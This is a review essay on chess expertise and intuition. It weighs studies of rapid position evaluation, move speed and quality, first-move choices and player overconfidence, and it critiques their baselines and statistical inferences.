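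Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus thought that experts don't use parts. *Expert Intuition under Time Pressure* (Burns, 2025) summarises their account, in which people acquire a skill in five stages. A novice chess player learns how each piece moves. An advanced beginner starts to notice features of real positions, such as a king in danger, and a competent player chooses a plan and cares about how it turns out. A proficient player sees the plan at once but still works out how to carry it out. An expert no longer needs to work that out, and moves pieces much as other people walk or talk.

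Both theories predict that strong players will judge a position well at a glance. Chassy and Gobet thought they could tell the theories apart by making positions more complex. If experts assemble the whole from its parts, a more complex position should take longer to assemble, so judgements after a fixed time should be less accurate. They took the Dreyfus view to predict no such effect.

### Five seconds to evaluate a position

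Chassy and colleagues tested 63 tournament players, including eight with Elo ratings above 2700, a level that only 39 players in the world had reached at the time. Each player saw 56 positions from recent games between strong professionals, for five seconds each. After a position disappeared, the player rated it on a seven-point scale from "Black has a decisive advantage" (−3) through "equal" (0) to "White has a decisive advantage" (+3). No king was in check or about to be checkmated. The researchers took the correct answers from a chess engine, Fritz 12, and defined a player's error as the number of steps between their answer and the engine's.

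| Group | Players | Average Elo rating | Average error, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate masters | 14 | 2106 | 1.58 |
| Masters | 15 | 2314 | 1.52 |
| International players | 17 | 2486 | 1.39 |
| World class | 17 | 2691 | 1.17 |

Stronger players made smaller errors, and they didn't take longer to answer. Across all 63 players, Elo rating accounted for 44% of the variance in average error. The fitted line was

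error = 3.148 − 0.000721 × Elo

so 100 more rating points went with an error about 0.07 steps smaller.

The 44% describes how closely errors followed ratings in this group of players, not how much of chess skill is intuition. It also depends on how widely the players' ratings vary. Chassy and colleagues contrast it with a study by Jerad Moxley, Anders Ericsson and others, in which the quality of players' chosen moves accounted for only 15% of the variance in skill. But as they acknowledge, their own players covered a wide range of strength and judged more positions, both of which tend to raise the figure.

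Chassy and colleagues also considered whether players had time to use explicit rules. Chess manuals tell players to compare king safety, material, pawn structure and several other things, but give no rule for combining them. The researchers add that just counting up to 24 pieces in words would take more than five seconds. This makes a full checklist unlikely, but a player could still notice one exposed king and base the answer on that. Players also usually took two to three seconds to answer after the board vanished, and a master who can hold a position in mind can go on calculating during that time. Nobody asked the players how they had decided, so the experiment doesn't show that they were unaware of how they did it.

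### What a player could score without looking

An average error of 1.58 steps means little without something to compare it with. The researchers chose the positions so that each of the seven evaluations was equally common. Someone who never looked at the screen and always answered "equal" would be off by three steps on the decisive positions, two on the clear advantages, one on the small advantages and none on the equal positions. The average is

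(3 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 3) / 7 ≈ 1.71

Someone who picked answers at random would average 2.29.

All four groups did far better than random answers, but the candidate masters' error was only 8% below that of a person who always says "equal", while the world-class players' error was 32% below it. The published analysis implies that players within a group differed by a standard deviation of about 0.19, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.48 to 1.68 for the candidate masters' error. Their five seconds therefore probably improved their score, but not by much. The fitted line reaches 1.71, the error from always saying "equal", at a rating of about 1990, just below the weakest players in the study. If the line continued below that rating, which it may not, ordinary club players would have scored better by always saying "equal" than by judging the positions.

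The average error may understate what the candidate masters knew, because it mixes knowing which side stands better with knowing by how much. Someone who always identified the better side, or saw that the position was equal, but called every advantage "small" would have an average error of 0.86, lower than that of the world-class group. A player who picks the right side still loses points for drawing the line between "clear" and "decisive" in a different place from Fritz. This resembles the difference between sensitivity and the response criterion in experiments on faint flashes, and researchers could separate the two here as well, for example by reporting how often each player chose the right side. They could also shuffle each player's 56 answers among the positions and see how much worse the score became, which would give a baseline that allows for the player's habits.

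The same calculation affects what Chassy and colleagues say about extreme positions. They found larger errors when one side was winning easily, and concluded that intuition is less accurate there. Their explanation is that experts seldom meet such positions and have little reason to study them, since players usually resign when they are clearly lost. But even people with no intuition would show this pattern:

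| Engine's evaluation | Average error if the person always says "equal" | Average error of random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive advantage | 3 | 3.00 |
| Clear advantage | 2 | 2.29 |
| Small advantage | 1 | 1.86 |
| Equal | 0 | 1.71 |

The scale has more room for error at its ends, and anyone who is unsure tends to answer near the middle. Answering near the middle makes sense for a player who knows that most positions in master games are fairly level. Chassy and colleagues also warn that they had few positions of each kind. Their result doesn't show that experts are worse at recognising a winning position without a comparison that adjusts for the scale's uneven room for error.

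### Whether complexity separates the theories

The simple positions averaged about 16 pieces and the complex ones about 25. Players were off by 1.31 steps on the simple positions and 1.50 on the complex ones. Chassy and colleagues conclude that experts build up their view of a position piece by piece, as template theory says, instead of grasping it immediately, as the Dreyfus brothers claimed.

The comparison is fair in one respect: both sets had the same mix of evaluations, so always answering "equal" would score 1.71 on each. But the theories don't disagree about complexity as clearly as the test requires. A defender of the Dreyfus view could say that experts see crowded positions as wholes but have had less practice with any particular one, because there are so many more of them. A crowded board also leaves more moves to play, so the engine's evaluation may depend on a long sequence of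 exchanges that no one could see in five seconds by any method.

Chassy and Gobet were testing their own theory, and the result fits it. A stronger test would vary the viewing time. If experts assemble a position from parts, their errors should fall more steeply with extra time on crowded boards than on simple ones. If they grasp the whole at once, another second or two should make little difference on either kind of board. Researchers could also move one piece in a corner that players tend to look at last, and see whether the change affects evaluations only after longer viewing.

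### Fast moves in professional games

Choosing a move in a real game differs from evaluating a position on a screen, but it gives researchers far more data. *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2026) examined more than 215,000 moves from around 3,600 games between professionals rated at least 2500. Official records gave the time each move took. The researchers used the engine Stockfish 17 to find the best move in each position, and counted a decision as good if the player chose that move. They left out each player's first 15 moves, which professionals often play from memory.

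The study compared moves by the same player in the same game, and adjusted for the stage of the game, whether the player was ahead, the time left on the clock, and how hard the position was. It measured difficulty by how many positions a chess engine had to examine, and by how much better the engine's best move was than its second best.

| | Classical (at least 2 hours each) | Rapid (usually 15 minutes) | Blitz (usually 3 minutes) |
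|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 80,633 | 62,825 | 73,945 |
| Change in the chance of playing the best move, for each extra minute spent | −1.8 points | −10.8 points | −55 points |

The blitz figure is large because a minute is a third of a player's starting time. Ten extra seconds of thought went with a fall of about 9 percentage points. Sunde and colleagues also sorted the moves in each format into ten equal groups by thinking time. The chance of playing the best move fell steadily from the quickest group to the slowest, by similar amounts in all three formats.

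Sunde, an economist at LMU Munich, summarised the result in the university's press release, *Complex decisions* (2026), by saying that "somebody who thinks for longer will make worse decisions". The study doesn't show that players should think less, because it didn't assign thinking times at random. Players chose how long to think, and they think longer when they are in trouble.

An invented example shows how this could produce the result even if thinking longer always helps. Suppose a grandmaster faces 100 familiar positions and 100 unfamiliar ones, all rated equally complex by a chess engine. In familiar positions, the grandmaster finds the best move 70% of the time after one minute and 75% after five. In unfamiliar positions, the figures are 30% and 45%. The grandmaster spends one minute on 90 of the familiar positions and 10 of the unfamiliar ones, and five minutes on the rest. The quick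 moves will be best 66% of the time and the slow ones only 48%, although the extra four minutes would have improved accuracy in both kinds of position.

Sunde and colleagues explain their result in much the same way. They think long decisions reflect difficulty that the player feels but the engine's measures miss. Their partial support comes from Maia, an engine trained to predict human moves without searching ahead. Players did better in positions where Maia's choice was close to the best move, which suggests that some good moves are easier for people to see. Adjusting for Maia's choices didn't remove the link between speed and quality, so if difficulty is the explanation, Maia captures only part of it. In a later interview, LMU's *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* (2026), Sunde distinguished "spending time" from "having time". With the time spent on a move held constant,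 players with more time left on the clock chose better moves.

Changing how much time players have is a more direct test of whether thinking helps. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, compared the play of 20 grandmasters in two pairs of tournaments at Wijk aan Zee in the Netherlands. In each pair, one tournament allowed an average of three minutes a move and the other 7.5 seconds. The researchers matched the games so that each player faced the same opponents at both speeds, and used an engine to calculate how much each move worsened the player's position, measured in pawns. The average loss was 0.20 pawns a move in the slow games and 0.38 in the fast ones. Eighteen of the 20 players did worse in the fast games.

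Vidulich and Tsang also studied 11 world championship matches, in which each player had to complete 40 moves in 150 minutes. In most parts of the game, moves that took less than a minute were more accurate than slower ones, much as Sunde and colleagues found. But fast moves became much worse from move 36 to move 40, when players were often running out of time. A champion who moves quickly has probably seen something good, unless the clock is about to run out.

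Vidulich and Tsang reject the view, which they attribute to Chassy and colleagues, that intuition is the main basis of expertise. Their evidence shows that even the best players need time to think, but it doesn't show how much of the gap between stronger and weaker players comes from thinking. If fast games weaken everyone's play by about the same amount, the stronger player will still usually win. In Bruce Burns's 2004 study of blitz tournaments, players' blitz rankings accounted for 64% to 81% of the variance in their rankings by ordinary rating. Chassy and colleagues accept that players calculate, and think that recognition and search alternate throughout a decision.

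Speed alone doesn't show that a move was intuitive. A player can think during the opponent's turn, predict the reply correctly and answer at once, so a move that took ten minutes of calculation looks instant. Vidulich and Tsang suggest testing this with an engine that replies immediately, so the human can't think during its turn. A slow move can also be intuitive if the player saw it in the first second and spent ten minutes checking it.

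### The first move that comes to mind

To separate the idea from the checking, researchers can record the first move a player thinks of as well as the final choice. Moxley, Ericsson and their colleagues did this in 2012. Players thought aloud for five minutes about each of several tactical positions, and a computer rated both moves. Final choices were better than first ideas, for stronger and weaker players alike. Overall, players kept their first idea 45% of the time, but this depended on the position, according to Vidulich and Tsang's account:

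| | Kept the first move in easy positions | Kept the first move in difficult positions |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger players (average Elo rating 2194) | 73% | 22% |
| Weaker players (average Elo rating 1836) | 50% | 25% |

The stronger players trusted their first idea mostly when the position was easy. The quality of the final move predicted skill better than the quality of the first move, accounting for 15.2% of the variance compared with 7.8%.

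Chassy and colleagues object that the first move a player mentions may not be an intuition. In de Groot's sessions, players spent about three minutes getting their bearings before they examined particular moves, so they might have been thinking for a while by the time they named one.

Medvegy, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, set a deadline instead. They gave 34 players four positions and, for each, 15 seconds to write down a move, 45 seconds to add others worth considering, and four minutes to calculate and make a final choice. Two grandmasters, using an engine, had rated the possible moves from 1 to 5. The study tested Take-the-First, a rule Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab proposed in 2003. According to this rule, experts think of good options before worse ones, so they can generate a few and choose the first.

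For the ten strongest players, with an average rating of 2506, the first move they thought of was better than the second and third, and four more minutes didn't improve their choices. The other players' moves showed no such order, and their choices did improve with time. But Medvegy and colleagues also expected from the rule that the strongest players would think of fewer moves, and those players thought of slightly more.

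Ten players and four positions are too few to establish that masters gain nothing from thinking longer. The test of whether the benefit of extra time depended on skill gave a p-value of 0.07, just missing the usual 0.05 threshold, so masters may well gain a little. A small gain would also fit better with the results of the grandmasters at Wijk aan Zee, who clearly did worse with less time.

Raab and a partly different team then repeated the experiment online with 92 German players and the same four positions (Raab, Klenk and colleagues, 2026, *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*). They deliberately recruited weaker players to see how much skill the rule requires. They found no significant difference in quality between the first, second, third and fourth moves players named. Players kept their first move as their final choice in 37.3% of cases, which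 Raab and colleagues take as a sign that players relied on the rule. However, players named only two or three moves on average, so someone who picked one of them at random would have kept the first about as often.

On the grandmasters' scale, the average rating was 2.32 for moves chosen in 15 seconds and 2.93 for moves chosen with more time, which makes it hard to accept the study's further conclusion that players' intuitive choices were no worse than their deliberate ones. The two first-move experiments are consistent with the simple explanation that a player's first idea becomes more reliable as the player improves, but they don't show how highly rated a player must be to rely on it without further thought.

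### When an expert's confidence deserves trust

A player deciding whether to check a first idea has no engine to consult, and may have to rely on how sure they feel. Daniel Kahneman, who had long studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who had long promoted expert intuition, worked together to establish when intuitive judgements deserve trust. They concluded that the environment must be predictable enough for there to be something to learn, and the person must have had the opportunity to learn it. How a judgement feels to the expert is not a reliable sign of its accuracy.

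Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that learning requires immediate and accurate feedback. Chess meets these requirements better than most professions. A player who leaves a queen undefended usually finds out on the next move. Feedback on a general judgement such as "White is better" is much less direct. White may win because of a blunder thirty moves later, and the player may then remember the judgement as correct. Players can now check such judgements with an engine straight after a game, but only if they recorded them beforehand.

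Good feedback doesn't guarantee that people judge themselves accurately. In *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,388 chess players from 22 countries, who had an average of 18.8 years of tournament experience. On average, players said their true strength was 89 Elo points above their official rating.

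The Elo system converts a difference in strength into an expected result. If one player is D points stronger than another, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

With D = 89, this is about 63%, so the average player expected to beat an equally rated opponent by about 1.7 to 1. If everyone in a group of equally rated players believed this, most would have to be wrong.

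A year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the strength they claimed, so the lag in improving players' ratings doesn't seem to explain most of the overconfidence. The lowest-rated players overestimated themselves most, and the top-rated players were about right. Part of this pattern could come from luck, since some players with low ratings have had a bad year and are stronger than their rating. But luck wouldn't explain an average gap of 89 points across the whole sample.

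In the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?*, the psychologist David Dunning calls overconfidence inevitable but thinks people can manage it. The top players' accuracy is some evidence that it is not inevitable, at least for people who have learned all they can about themselves from a rating.

These results concern players' opinions of their overall strength. Players could overrate their strength and still know well which individual judgements to doubt. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to collect a confidence rating with every judgement and measure players' metacognitive accuracy, as vision researchers do. Chassy and colleagues could have added such a rating to each of their 56 positions without changing anything else.

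### Recording the feeling as well as the judgement

The grandmaster Vincent Keymer, whom Raab and colleagues quote, said in 2023 that in positions he knows, "my feeling tells me what to do". Accuracy measures the judgement but not the feeling, so a study that records only accuracy can't show whether Gobet and Chassy are right that emotion is a mark of expert intuition.

Few studies record both what players felt and how good their moves were. Raab and colleagues came close by asking players, after each final choice, to rate their thinking on a scale from intuitive to "well thought through". The average rating was slightly towards the intuitive end. Their main results relate this rating to players' other descriptions of the move, such as whether its aim was short-term, but not to how good the move was. The question also came after four minutes of calculation, and it asked how players had thought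 rather than what they had felt. Some players, especially the stronger ones, said they had felt unsure of their choices, but the study didn't measure this.

In 2023, Chassy, Lahaye and Gobet tested the role of emotion by giving chess experts a version of Sternberg's memory task. They reported that templates, but not emotions, helped information pass between long-term and working memory. This is evidence against one way emotion might help experts, but a feeling could still accompany a good judgement without speeding up memory.

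Vidulich and Tsang suggest recording brain activity during play, using electrodes on the scalp or light that detects changes in blood oxygen. They expect an effortless judgement to show less mental work than one that requires calculation. The recordings might help distinguish intuition from deliberation when both are fast, but players would still have to report whether an effortless judgement felt like certainty, unease or nothing.

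Researchers could combine the methods by repeating the five-second experiment and asking players about their feelings. After evaluating each position, players would describe in a few words what they had felt about it, if anything, and rate how strong the feeling was. If stronger feelings went with smaller errors, even among positions of equal difficulty, the feelings would help predict how accurate a judgement was. If not, players would have reason to distrust them.

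The same experiment could test whether players know what their judgements are based on. Morris and colleagues inferred people's reasons for choosing homes from a hundred choices and compared them with the reasons people gave. A computer could similarly use a hundred chess evaluations to estimate how much each player's answers depended on king safety, material, space and other factors. Players would then say how much weight they had given each factor. If a player's evaluations were accurate and closely followed king safety, but the player sincerely said they had relied on the pawns, this would be evidence of good judgement whose basis the player could not state. If the player named king safety, the judgement might still have been fast and accurate, but it would not fit the usual idea of intuition as knowing without knowing why.
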